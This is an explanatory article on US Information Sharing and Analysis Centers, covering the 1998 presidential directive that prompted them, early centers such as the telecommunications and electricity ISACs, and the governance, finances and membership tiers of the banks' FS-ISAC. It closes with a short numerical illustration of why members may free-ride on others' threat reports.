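# Information Sharing and Analysis Centers and Organizations: US government prompting and industry self-governance

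## What information sharing centers do

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is an organization through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. It collects reports from its members, analyzes them and passes the results on to the rest. American banks, electric utilities, water systems, airlines, carmakers and hospitals all have ISACs. Most of the information shared concerns cyberattacks, though many centers also handle physical dangers. A 1998 presidential directive asked each major industry to set up an ISAC, and the first ones opened in 1999. By 2026, the National Council of ISACs, their coordinating body, had 28 member organizations. The Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO) is a broader legal category that includes ISACs and groups formed on any other basis, such as a region or a shared threat.

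The US government asked for information sharing centers but left their design, membership and funding largely to the industries. Companies could therefore decide whether to build a center, what it would do and how much information to share with it.

### Critical infrastructure, sectors and lead agencies

The federal government takes an interest because a system's failure can harm many people besides its owner. *Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the example of a fire at a small natural gas station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and automakers temporarily stopped production. One utility owned the station, and its own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly.

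The usual legal definition of critical infrastructure, which Congress set in 2001, is systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own much of it. Presidential directives divide it into 16 sectors, including financial services, energy, water, communications and health care, and assign each a lead agency, formally called its sector risk management agency. The Treasury works with banks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with water utilities, and the Department of Energy with power, oil and gas companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads or shares the lead in ten sectors, mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

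The U.S. Code's section on *Sector Risk Management Agencies* (2021) requires a lead agency to offer expertise to the owners in its sector, assess the sector's risks and serve as its day-to-day federal contact. The agency must also help companies and government share threat information, including through ISAOs, but Congress did not tell the agencies to run those organizations. Some lead agencies also regulate the companies they are supposed to help. They usually keep the two jobs separate, but that may do little to reassure a company with an embarrassing breach to report.

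### Why competitors warn one another

Attackers often use the same tools and methods against many organizations, so what the first victim learns is useful to the next (Route Fifty, *NIST drafts cyber threat info sharing guidance*, 2014). *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual for the federal standards institute NIST, describes other benefits of sharing. When several organizations independently observe the same thing, each can be more confident in it. Reports from across an industry can reveal a campaign against that industry that no single company would recognize from its own logs. A company that acts on a warning also protects others by making it harder for the attack to spread.

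Banks can share a list of hostile internet addresses while revealing little about the rates and service on which they compete. Reporting an attack is more sensitive, because it means admitting that the attack had some success, and the report may reach customers, plaintiffs or regulators. Companies that pool information also need to avoid looking like a cartel. The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), the banks' center, therefore forbids members in its *Operating Rules* to discuss prices, sales terms or business plans, or to organize boycotts of suppliers. Congress has added legal protections for those who share information.

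A harder problem is that the company that sends a warning already has the information, so its report protects others. It may get a useful warning from someone else, but it would get that warning even if it had shared nothing. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2019 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that voluntary programs can encourage this kind of free-riding, with companies benefiting from the general improvement in security while keeping their own information to themselves. Centers have only mild remedies. FS-ISAC, for example, considers how much a person has shared before admitting them to the regional committees that set its threat levels.

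### The path of a warning

Suppose a bank clerk opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. The file installs a small program that contacts a server abroad every few minutes. The bank's security staff notice the traffic, disconnect the computer, and record the server's internet address and the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Both are indicators, meaning technical signs of an attack that other organizations can look for on their own networks. Indicators are the simplest kind of threat information. Johnson and colleagues also count descriptions of attackers' methods, recommended settings for security tools, and the findings of investigations as threat information.

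The bank now decides whether to tell anyone. If it belongs to FS-ISAC, it may submit the two indicators through the center's alert platform or by email, but it has no duty to do so. The center names the bank in the alert only if the bank explicitly agrees. Otherwise, the bank is anonymous only to other members, because the center's software first confirms who sent the report.

The same software then extracts the indicators from the report and compares them with earlier reports and with databases the center subscribes to. The comparison might show, for example, that the address was used in an attack on an insurer a month earlier. An analyst reads the submission, removes anything that would identify the bank or its customers, and adds the results of the comparison. This review matters because a wrong indicator does harm. If the address belongs to a server that also hosts legitimate businesses,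 every member that blocks it also blocks those businesses. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise sharing groups to have a way to correct and withdraw indicators after sending them out.

Before the alert leaves, it needs a label to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. Centers use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The version in FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* works like this:

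| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the recipients whom the source specifies |
| AMBER | Staff of the member firm who need to know, and service providers who help protect the firm and have a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| GREEN | Other members, trusted government and infrastructure partners, and contracted service providers, but never through a public channel |
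| WHITE | Anyone, subject to copyright |

FS-ISAC's wording is slightly behind the standard. Version 2.0, which FIRST has treated as authoritative since August 2022, renamed WHITE as CLEAR. It also added AMBER+STRICT, as the SANS Internet Storm Center noted, which restricts information to the recipient's organization. The Ohio bank chose no label, so its report is AMBER by default under FS-ISAC's rules.

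A label is an instruction and does not physically prevent a recipient from forwarding the message. At FS-ISAC, the membership agreement makes labels binding, and a firm that leaves the center must still respect the limits on AMBER and RED material. A subpoena can override the agreement, but the party that receives it must try, as far as the law allows, to warn FS-ISAC in time to seek a protective order.

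The center sends the alert to the groups of members whose profiles it fits. Members that take the automated feed also receive the indicators in a standard format that their security tools can read automatically. The firewall at a second bank, in Oregon, adds the address to its blocked list within minutes. Speed matters because an attacker can abandon one server and rent another. The Oregon staff then search their old logs and find that one of their own computers contacted the same address two days earlier. If they report that, the center can send out a fuller warning. But they may just as well clean the computer without reporting it, and then the center doesn't learn that the Ohio bank's report helped.

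### Reports, calls, exercises and physical threats

Alerts of this kind are the core of the work, but members also pay for contact with people who do the same job. FS-ISAC runs a secure chat service for its member firms and holds regional calls twice a month, in which its analysts review current threats and outside speakers give briefings. It arranges special calls when a single problem needs its own discussion, and crisis calls when members need to find out quickly what is happening at other firms. Its analysts also write longer reports, some for technical staff and some for executives.

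Most centers can take incident reports and issue warnings at any hour, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, and some help members respond to an attack. Many run exercises in which staff practice responding to a crisis. The ISAO Standards Organization's checklist of services that such bodies may offer includes analyzing malicious software in a test environment, which few small companies could arrange for themselves.

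Information sharing centers also deal with physical threats, because a storm, an intruder or a bomb threat can disrupt service at a utility or a bank as easily as a hacker can. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes most ISACs as covering every type of emergency. At FS-ISAC, a committee of mostly business continuity managers and physical security specialists issues a separate advisory on physical threats in North America, while other committees set the cyber threat level for each region of the world.

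### How a center differs from its neighbors

Several other bodies handle some of the same information, often with the same people in the room.

An ISAC ordinarily depends on what its members volunteer, whereas a regulator can require companies to report. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding orders requiring pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Members of an ISAC volunteer more when regulators cannot see what they share. FS-ISAC keeps regulators and supervisors out of its member channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for purposes such as defending their agency's own systems. It runs a separate forum for central banks, regulators and supervisors, and in its *CERES Operating Rules* it promises them much the same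 anonymity as members get.

Trade associations represent an industry's interests, above all to lawmakers, and have often founded centers. According to the State of Wyoming's guidance for utilities, the water sector's national associations and research foundations set up its center, WaterISAC, in 2002 in coordination with the EPA. WaterISAC is also the operations arm of the Water Sector Coordinating Council, a separate body.

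A sector coordinating council is an industry group that discusses policy with government. It might advise on how a federal program should treat small utilities, while an ISAC tells those utilities which address to block. The councils used to organize and govern themselves. In March 2025 DHS abolished the legal framework that let them meet federal officials in private, and in July 2026 it established a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, under which CISA must approve the councils, their leaders and their members, as HSToday reported in *ANCHOR-CI*. The approval requirement applies to the councils. ISACs organize independently, even where a council supports them, but they still have an interest in the outcome. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) carried a warning from one of the center's directors, Jennifer Lyn Walker, that the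 new system lacked the liability protections of the old one.

Government emergency response teams resemble ISACs in their daily work of collecting indicators and publishing warnings, but public employees staff them and they serve the whole country. CISA does this job in the United States, and it has also offered infrastructure owners free services such as scanning their systems for weaknesses. FS-ISAC has two liaisons to CISA's operations center, who pass government reports on to the banks. FS-ISAC shares a member's information with its government partners only with that member's permission. The National Council of ISACs maintains that many centers have issued useful warnings faster than government, but it offers no figures to support this.

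Commercial vendors sell threat data to anyone who pays, and their customers don't have to contribute any. Centers and vendors are not entirely separate, since FS-ISAC checks its indicators against commercial subscriptions and admits vendors as a separate class of participant, without access to the alert platform. But a center can offer its members' own experience, which a vendor may not have. FS-ISAC preserves this difference in a small way by counting information a member read on the internet as a submission only if the member can connect it to events at its own firm.

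Not every ISAC is a private body controlled by its members. The National Council of ISACs describes the communications ISAC, for example, as a partnership between industry and government.

### Five questions for comparing centers

Since the label "ISAC" settles so little about how a body works, five questions help to tell one center from another.

A federal request can lead an industry to form a center that it does not much want. Food and agriculture companies formed one in 2002 and closed it in 2008 because too few people used it. They continued as a special interest group within the information technology industry's center and took the ISAC name again only in 2023. Space companies, by contrast, founded their center in 2019 even though space is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

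An information sharing center may be controlled by a board that answers to its members, by a parent organization, or partly by the government. Whoever controls the center can decide what happens to a sensitive report, and companies consider that before they send one.

Some centers rely on voluntary membership dues. Others rely on public money or on assessments, which are compulsory charges on the companies in an industry. Members' willingness to pay dues shows that they value the service, but dues can exclude the small organizations that most need help.

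FS-ISAC restricts membership to regulated financial firms and financial trade associations. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up to receive only critical notices. Narrow membership makes it easier for members to be candid, but it also leaves nonmembers without the AMBER warnings.

Of the five questions, who can check the results is usually the hardest to answer. Confidentiality encourages banks to report attacks, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing the reports and judging whether they did any good. Even the center can't count the cases where a member blocks an address without telling it. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of the federal infrastructure partnerships.

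## The 1998 directive that asked industry to build the centers

On May 22, 1998, President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, usually called PDD-63, which set the terms on which American industries would build their ISACs. Most of the directive concerns how the federal government should organize itself. Only three paragraphs, in an annex, describe the center that industry was to create, and they leave most of the decisions to industry.

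The idea of information clearinghouses came from a commission that Clinton appointed in 1996. Moteff (2001) recounts in *Critical Infrastructures*, a background paper for Congress, that the commission found no immediate crisis but worried that more and more people knew how to use computers, hacking tools were easy to find on the web, and common network protocols had weaknesses. Because companies owned much of the infrastructure, the commission thought the government's main job, apart from protecting its own systems, was to collect and pass on information about methods of attack and defense.

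Clinton wanted the country to be able, within five years, to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack, so that any interruption would be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and do little harm. He had direct authority over only the federal part of that infrastructure.

### Markets first, regulation last

Clinton reasoned that an attack would probably hit both companies and government agencies, so neither could remove the danger alone. He thought they needed a partnership and that compulsion would get in its way. He therefore told officials to avoid, as far as feasible, increasing regulation or imposing unfunded mandates, which are orders that come without the money to carry them out. Market incentives were to be "the first choice," and agencies could regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being.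 Even then, they first had to consider alternatives such as economic incentives or better information for companies. Clinton also preferred that owners' participation in the national protection system be voluntary.

Clinton still kept compulsion as an option. Another guideline kept the government's full powers, including regulation and law enforcement, available "as appropriate." He also ordered a study of whether the government should require or subsidize insurance for some infrastructure companies. But a threat of regulation works best when companies know what would trigger it, and the directive contains no test for a material market failure.

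The directive gave federal agencies much firmer instructions than it gave industry. They had 180 days to plan how to protect their own critical systems and two years to carry out the plans, partly so that the government could serve as a model for industry.

### The FBI's center and industry's center

Clinton wanted a government body and an industry body to exchange warnings. The government body was the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), which the FBI had set up in February 1998. Clinton now authorized the FBI to expand it. NIPC would assess threats, issue warnings and investigate attacks. Its staff would include investigators from the FBI and the Secret Service, along with people on loan from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the lead agencies. Other federal departments had to tell NIPC about threats and attacks, as far as the law allowed.

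The ISAC was to be the private counterpart to NIPC. Richard Clarke, Clinton's National Coordinator for infrastructure protection, was to consult the owners of infrastructure and "strongly encourage" them to create it. The private sector would determine the center's design, its functions and its relation to NIPC, with the government's advice and help. Clarke had 180 days to identify ways the government could help with the start-up, but this instruction came with no promise of money.

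The directive suggests that, besides circulating warnings within industry, the center could send companies' reports to NIPC, with sensitive details removed, and distribute NIPC's information to companies. The center was not to interfere with direct contact between a company and the government.

Clinton suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, as a model. He admired its extensive exchanges with people outside the federal government and thought industry's center might copy them. The center would have technical expertise and no regulatory or law enforcement mission. It would compile baseline statistics to make unusual patterns easier to spot, and keep a library of past incidents. Banks were supposed to be able to report intrusions without expecting prosecution, just as hospitals can report outbreaks to epidemiologists.

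The comparison with the CDC is limited because the CDC is a government agency with a public budget, and its disease statistics rest partly on state laws that require doctors and laboratories to report certain illnesses. The ISAC would have no guaranteed budget, and no one would be required to report to it. It could also decide how much use the government made of its library. The center would have no police role, but its main federal partner was part of the FBI.

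### What the directive left open

Clinton did not settle who would pay to run the center after it opened. He set no rules on membership, so the founders could decide whether to admit small companies, what to charge them and whom to turn away. Companies had no duty to share information with the center, and the center had no duty to share it with the government. However, the government's NIPC was to send its attack warnings to any such center, whether or not it received anything in return.

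The directive lists qualities on which success would depend, such as timeliness, accessibility and "acceptability," but gives no way to measure them. Clarke had to report every year on the directive as a whole, but he had no target for how many companies should join an ISAC, how many incidents they should report or how long a warning should take. The center had no deadline either. It was unclear whether an industry that never built a center, or built one that nobody used, would have shown the "material failure" that would justify regulation.

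Clinton foresaw some of these problems. He ordered studies of companies' liability when they share information, legal obstacles to sharing, and better protection for trade secrets. He also planned an advisory council of infrastructure owners and state and local officials, whose duties came to include monitoring the development of ISACs. But Moteff reports that the order establishing the council came only in July 1999, and that Clinton put forward 18 names for it just before leaving office in January 2001. The first ISACs therefore opened before the council had any members.

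### From one center to many

The three paragraphs on the ISAC refer throughout to a single center, to serve as a clearinghouse within and among the sectors. A passage on NIPC in the same annex mentions private "centers" in the plural, so the drafters may not have decided whether there would be one or several. By 2001, as Moteff observed, the idea had changed to one center for each sector.

The change fit the government's existing approach to industry, in which each lead agency was looking for a coordinator to represent its sector. The sectors also differed greatly: banks, telecommunications companies and energy companies had more experience working together or with the government, while some other sectors consisted of small local organizations. Competitors in one industry already had to worry about trusting each other and about antitrust law, and a single center would have added companies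 from every other industry.

Officials adopted the sector model after discussions with industry. The White House's *National Plan for Information Systems Protection* (2000) encouraged ISACs for the major sectors and again left their design to the private sector, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (April 2001). The banks had already opened theirs in October 1999.

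The early centers took different forms. The banks hired a contractor to analyze all the members' data in one place. The electricity industry used its reliability council, which already coordinated responses to power disruptions. In January 2001, 19 large technology companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, announced a center that a security company would operate. In mid-2001, water utilities were still considering what kind of center would suit them. Emergency medicine had no center, and the Department of Health and Human Services hadn't yet found a coordinator for it.

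Separate centers allowed each industry to choose an arrangement its companies would accept, but left no private center with a view of attacks across the whole economy. Companies tried to fill part of this gap through the Partnership for Critical Infrastructure Security, which first met in December 1999 and studied how the sectors depended on one another. The ISACs formed their own National Council in 2003.

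### Telecommunications: a new label for an existing body

The telecommunications industry did not have to build a center because telephone companies and federal agencies had worked together since 1984 in the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications (NCC). The NCC was originally set up to keep the government's communications working in emergencies. In 1998 it ran a 120-day trial in which participants reported unusual computer activity, and then made this reporting part of its regular work.

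In June 1999 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), through which the industry advises the president, concluded that the NCC already performed the main functions of an ISAC. NSTAC's *Information Sharing/Critical Infrastructure Protection Task Force Report* (2000) states that Clarke signed a memorandum on January 18, 2000, agreeing with the committee and supporting a Defense Department official's decision to designate the NCC as an ISAC. The NCC formally began operating as one in March, according to NSTAC's *Telecommunications Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. The first phase closely followed the NCC's existing operations and used its members, among them AT&T, Sprint and MCI WorldCom.

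Relabeling the NCC made sense because it had just shown that it could handle a large exchange of information. Many people had feared that old software would misread the date and fail when the year 2000 began. Eighty-two companies in 41 countries reported the state of their networks to the NCC at least ten times over the changeover, and the NCC posted summaries every four hours. NSTAC credited much of this success to trust that companies and officials had already built.

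But the committee listed other conditions that had helped. Everyone recognized the threat and knew the deadline. A law protected the information and those who provided it, the government funded centers to support the process, and participants knew that the data would eventually be deleted. A permanent ISAC would have no fixed deadline and no promise to delete its data, and in 2000 it lacked equivalent legal protection. NSTAC asked the president to support a new law.

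Relabeling also made the number of ISACs a poor measure of what the directive had achieved, because the government could count a telecommunications ISAC before much had changed in practice. The new ISAC was not the private body that Clinton had described, since the National Communications System, an interagency federal organization, managed it. Moteff pointed out that federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, had seats at the NCC, so investigators might learn of an incident without any formal report.

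### What NIPC received in return

GAO found that by early 2001, NIPC had developed two-way information sharing with only one of three centers, the electricity industry's.

NIPC and the electricity industry's reliability council had agreed on what was worth reporting. Reporting stayed voluntary, but the council encouraged utilities to report unscheduled outages, degraded operations and serious threats. NIPC promised to log and acknowledge each report immediately, and to pass it on only under agreed rules. In December 2000, information from the industry led to the discovery of a potentially damaging way to attack computers, and to a warning for the industry and the public.

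The telecommunications ISAC received calls and alerts from NIPC but, as of December 2000, had sent no incident reports back. ISAC officials said that members had seen nothing important enough to share. The ISAC had not agreed with NIPC on what counted as important, and its member companies had failed to agree on a threshold among themselves because their monitoring software and internal standards differed.

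The banks' center accepted information from the government but gave government bodies no access to its own. It did not warn NIPC about the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by email in May 2000, although officials at both organizations told GAO that the center knew about the virus hours before NIPC did.

Whether industry or government ran a center does not explain which centers sent reports to NIPC. The banks' own center and the federally managed telecommunications center did not, while the electricity center, under an industry council, did. Clear reporting criteria probably helped, but the electricity industry also had a long history of working with the FBI, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

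NIPC was also not a very attractive partner. Companies worried that dealing with law enforcement would be expensive, on top of the usual risk to their reputations. Robert Dacey told a Senate subcommittee in May 2001, in GAO testimony titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, that NIPC had 13 of the 24 analysts its officials thought it needed. The job of heading its analysis and warning section had been vacant for about half of the center's existence. NIPC had issued 81 warnings and related products, and most of the warnings concerned attacks already under way. A bank might reasonably have doubted that it would get much in return for reporting to NIPC. The administration nonetheless claimed to have "overcome the mistrust" between the government and critical industry groups in the White House's *Report of the President of the United States*, sent to Congress in 2001.

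### How later presidents changed the terms

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved most of NIPC from the FBI to the new DHS and gave information sharing organizations a legal definition. President George W. Bush then replaced PDD-63 with the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003), which told DHS and the lead agencies to "continue to encourage the development of information sharing and analysis mechanisms." The directive kept the voluntary approach but dropped Clinton's rule that markets come first and his description of a center, so a "mechanism" could be almost anything.

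The first National Infrastructure Protection Plan, in 2006, defined the role of ISACs more clearly. It described them as "an example of an effective private sector information-sharing and analysis mechanism," as quoted by NDISAC, the defense industry's center. Under the plan, ISACs would typically do the operational work of sharing information within their sectors, but they were not required, and an industry could still choose another arrangement.

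In *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-21* of February 2013, President Barack Obama called for two national centers under DHS, one for physical infrastructure and one for cyber infrastructure. He acknowledged that their success would depend partly on information from infrastructure owners, but he did not mention ISACs. He gave DHS 150 days to evaluate the existing partnership with industry and 240 days to produce a new national plan, which had to include a way to measure the nation's ability to manage risks to infrastructure. That requirement went further than anything in the 1998 directive, although the measure would not necessarily show whether a particular ISAC was useful.

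The larger break came under President Joe Biden. In his *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), he wrote that voluntary approaches had "meaningfully mitigated risk over the past decade, but more must be done." The memorandum made setting and enforcing minimum security requirements a primary federal responsibility. Clinton had treated regulation as a last resort, but Biden told agencies to use their existing regulatory powers and to propose new ones to Congress where those fell short. He still wanted companies and government to exchange information, but alongside compulsory standards.

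In March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of all federal infrastructure, continuity and preparedness policies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The order also shifted more responsibility for preparedness to states, localities and individuals, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. It called for a *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the White House released in June 2026.

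### Whether the government gave away too much

The best argument for leaving the design to industry is that the government knew too little about the systems it wanted to protect. For example, when NIPC tried to list the country's most important facilities, FBI field agents had identified more than 5,000 by early 2001, but GAO found that they had no consistent method. One agent had used a telephone book as a main source, and another had left out facilities that he considered too sensitive to list. The agents had recorded over 800 facilities in one large city and only 34 in another. Companies could have corrected the list, but they hesitated to tell the FBI which of their assets mattered most.

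That hesitation also has to do with trust. If Clinton had insisted on government access, the banks might not have built a center, or might have built one and told it little. Forcing them to share would probably have required new legislation, and companies can still file uninformative reports when reporting is mandatory. The telecommunications center suggests that federal management alone would not have solved the problem.

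Critics can reply that the government gave up leverage it could have kept without designing the centers itself. Officials could have made start-up help or official recognition depend on a few modest conditions, such as agreeing on reporting criteria with NIPC, publishing a yearly count of the incidents members reported, or accepting an occasional outside review. Withholding NIPC's warnings from centers that sent nothing back would have been a bad way to bargain, since it would have left power plants and banks exposed. Some industries might have refused even the modest conditions, though the electricity industry's agreement with NIPC suggests that a shared set of reporting criteria, at least, was realistic.

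Letting industry design the centers looks reasonable on balance, but not asking for evidence of results looks like the more serious mistake. Without that evidence, officials had no good way to tell whether a quiet center was protecting its members or doing nothing, or when Clinton's exception for market failure should apply. More federal control would not necessarily have helped, because the government often did its own part poorly. CSC 2.0 (2023), a successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, found flaws in both the design and the implementation of public-private collaboration. It argued that differences among the lead agencies in structure, resources and capabilities made those flaws worse.

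## The banks' center, owned and paid for by its members

Before FS-ISAC opened, people shared news of security problems at banks mainly with friends. In 1999 a committee of bankers and officials was sharing warnings informally, so some firms heard about a threat while others did not know about it, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Treasury's Ongoing Efforts as the Lead Agency* (2003). More than 50 financial institutions founded the center that year, as Nextgov's *Treasury to expand info center* (2003) reported, and it was fully operational on October 1.

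The founders set up the center as a limited liability company owned by its members. Their contractor, Predictive Systems, handled members' reports. The Treasury, as the banks' lead agency, attended meetings and gave advice when members asked, but had no vote.

Membership fees at first ranged from $13,000 to $125,000, depending on the level of service, and the center later cut the price of basic service to $7,000 a year. GAO reported in January 2003 that the center had 61 members, which by FS-ISAC's own estimate held over 90% of the industry's assets. Federal regulators at the time supervised almost 19,000 banks, savings associations and credit unions, so very few of them belonged to the center. Its chairperson told GAO that increasing participation was one of the center's challenges.

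### The Treasury's $2 million

FS-ISAC's leaders planned a "next-generation" center that would offer some warnings to the whole industry, and they considered asking trade groups or the federal government to pay for it. In December 2003 the Treasury agreed to buy $2 million in services. Its *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003) described the purchase as a one-time expense to upgrade the center's technology. The money was supposed to turn a platform for about 80 institutions into one that could serve all 30,000 in the sector. The new center would also cover physical threats and warn members by telephone and fax if the internet failed.

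The contract required more than 16 quantitative measures of the center's effectiveness, a condition Clinton had not attached to his encouragement in 1998. The measures were for the Treasury and the center's leaders, and the announcement did not promise to publish them.

Basic membership became free, and three paid levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000. The Treasury expected dues to cover all the center's costs by the end of fiscal year 2005. The Treasury's help went slightly beyond the $2 million. According to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2004), it also intended to pay the Boston Consulting Group, which had written the rebuilt center's business plan, to prepare the center's service agreements.

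Federal agencies have since become paying customers of FS-ISAC. In November 2021 the board that runs federal employees' retirement savings plan bought a $31,000 membership without competitive bidding, according to SAM Daily's *Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) Gold Membership* (2021). Federal Compass' *Treasury Awarded Contracts* also lists a Treasury purchase order to FS-ISAC.

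### Who controls the center now

Members no longer own FS-ISAC in the ordinary sense. It is a nonprofit business league, a tax category that also includes chambers of commerce. Its 2024 tax filing, which Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc* reproduces, lists 2003 as the year it was formed. If it closed, its remaining assets would go to another nonprofit, not its members. Some members, but not all, have the right to elect the board.

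The board's 15 voting directors come from the membership, according to FS-ISAC's *Who we are*. The center sorts its members into nine tiers, largely by size. Firms in the top five tiers elect the directors. Firms in the other four can win a board seat but cannot vote for directors. Even the voting members cannot approve or reject the board's decisions.

FS-ISAC invites banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies, financial technology firms and suppliers of back-office systems to apply, and vets each applicant before admitting it. An approved firm signs a membership agreement that binds it to the center's operating rules. It also names a primary contact, who decides which employees get accounts on the alert platform and must tell the center immediately when one of them leaves. Employees may not share accounts.

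The clearest penalty in FS-ISAC's rules is for antitrust violations, such as discussing prices. After reviewing the violation, the board can end the firm's membership and keep the rest of its annual fee. If FS-ISAC and a member cannot settle a dispute over another breach, such as a leaked alert, they go to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on the member's region. Neither side may reveal that the arbitration took place unless both agree or the law requires it, so it is hard for outsiders to learn how often FS-ISAC punishes misuse. The rules set no penalty for a member that never reports anything.

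### What the dues buy

FS-ISAC sets dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it estimates from criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers (FS-ISAC, *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy*, 2023). The document lists the tiers but not their prices. The $31,000 that the retirement board paid in 2021 is a rough guide at best, since no current tier is called "Gold".

The table combines the benefits that FS-ISAC listed for 2025 with the voting rights in the 2024 tax filing that Siviq reproduces.

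| Tier | Accounts on the alert platform | Automated feed of indicators | Twice-monthly regional calls | May join a threat committee | Votes for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (highest) | Unlimited | Included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 100 | Included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 75 | Included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 50 | Included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | Extra fee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
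| 5 | 10 | Extra fee | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 4 | Extra fee | No | No | No |
| 7 | 3 | Not offered | No | No | No |
| 8 (lowest) | 1 | Not offered | No | No | No |

Members in every tier get alerts, analysts' reports, the chat service, help during major incidents and some exercises, although FS-ISAC can restrict particular alerts by tier. Security chiefs from members in tier 3 and above meet confidentially each month. Only members in tiers S and 1 can join the team that coordinates what firms tell the press in a crisis.

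FS-ISAC's revenue rose from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*. In 2024, 97.9% of it came from program services, the work the center charges for, and none came from contributions. Some of the program revenue may not be dues, since FS-ISAC told Congress in 2018 that sponsors and partners also help fund it. A federal agency's membership would presumably count as program revenue too. Program revenue averages less than $10,000 for each of the center's more than 5,000 members, which include both small credit unions and global banks.

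Relying on customers has not kept the center's finances steady. It lost about $13.5 million from 2018 through 2021, with a loss every year, and at the end of 2020 its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.2 million. In 2022 its program revenue rose by almost a third, and it received $4.1 million in contributions, a tax-form category that covers both private gifts and government grants.

Membership has also risen and fallen, from under 100 in the early years to over 4,700 by March 2014 and about 7,000 in May 2018, then down to more than 5,000 in the 2024 filing. FS-ISAC may have changed how it counts members, so the drop may not mean that 2,000 firms left. But 5,000 is only a sixth of the 30,000 institutions that the Treasury hoped to reach, and FS-ISAC now has members in many other countries.

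The center's public tax filings make its finances fairly easy to check. They list the chief executive's compensation, which was $1.57 million in 2024, but not the number of members that reported an attack.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

On September 18, 2012, a group calling itself the Cyber Fighters of Izz ad-Din al-Qassam announced online that it would attack two American financial institutions in retaliation for an anti-Islamic video on YouTube. The attackers used distributed denial-of-service attacks, flooding bank websites with traffic so that customers could not get through. A government timeline from the National Security Archive shows one attack lasting from noon on September 19 until 3 a.m. the next day. Another interrupted a different institution's website that afternoon. By October 19 the attackers had hit or threatened 14 large institutions, according to *Cyber Attacks* (2012),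 an alert from the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group for the largest firms.

An information sharing center should be useful in a campaign like this. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers had broken into thousands of web servers and were using them to overwhelm the banks. A bank under attack could warn the others about those servers, and they could adjust their filters before they were attacked.

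It is harder to say how much of this happened through FS-ISAC. The Roundtable wrote in October that it was working with the center and with its own member companies. But SecurityWeek called the sharing of attack details in the first weeks "rudimentary." One security executive told SC Media that bank chief executives often learned about the attacks from the news. The chief executives began meeting regularly with FS-ISAC and other industry groups only afterward.

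Doug Johnson, a bankers' association official who sat on FS-ISAC's board, gave a more favorable account to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Doug Johnson* (2014). He acknowledged that the attacks had strained large, regional and community banks, but said they had not exposed customers' information or damaged the integrity of bank systems. He credited the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a joint response body that included FS-ISAC representatives, with getting useful information to several industries. FS-ISAC's members could also exchange technical details with the federal response team through an email list. Johnson was defending an arrangement he helped to run, and he cited the response as a success without estimating how much disruption it had prevented.

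FS-ISAC probably helped by giving banks and officials an established way to exchange details, but the record does not show how much difference it made. American Banker judged that the attacks had done little serious harm, but also that the attackers had only wanted to stop the websites from working. The banks' own defenses may also have limited the damage, and so may the attackers' decision to announce some of their plans in public.

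The center made a stronger claim about a later campaign, in 2020, when one attacker sent extortion notes to more than 100 financial firms, threatening to disrupt their websites, and moved methodically through Europe, the Americas and Asia. FS-ISAC's *More than 100 Financial Services Firms Hit with DDoS Extortion Attacks* (2021) credited sharing across borders with reducing the impact. This is plausible, because an attacker who works through one region at a time gives later targets a chance to prepare. But the center was assessing its own work, and a good test would compare the firms it warned with similar firms that got no warning.

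### Why paying members may still keep quiet

Suppose ten banks belong to a center and each has suffered one attack it could report. A report costs the bank that files it 10, counting staff time and the risk of embarrassment, and is worth 3 to each of the other nine. Each report produces 27 in benefits at a cost of 10, so the banks as a group are better off if everyone reports. If they all do, each bank receives nine reports together worth 27, spends 10 on its own and nets 17.

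Now suppose one bank keeps its attack secret. It still receives the other nine reports, so it nets 27. Keeping quiet saves a bank 10 no matter how many others report. If all ten banks follow this reasoning, nobody reports and each ends up with 0.

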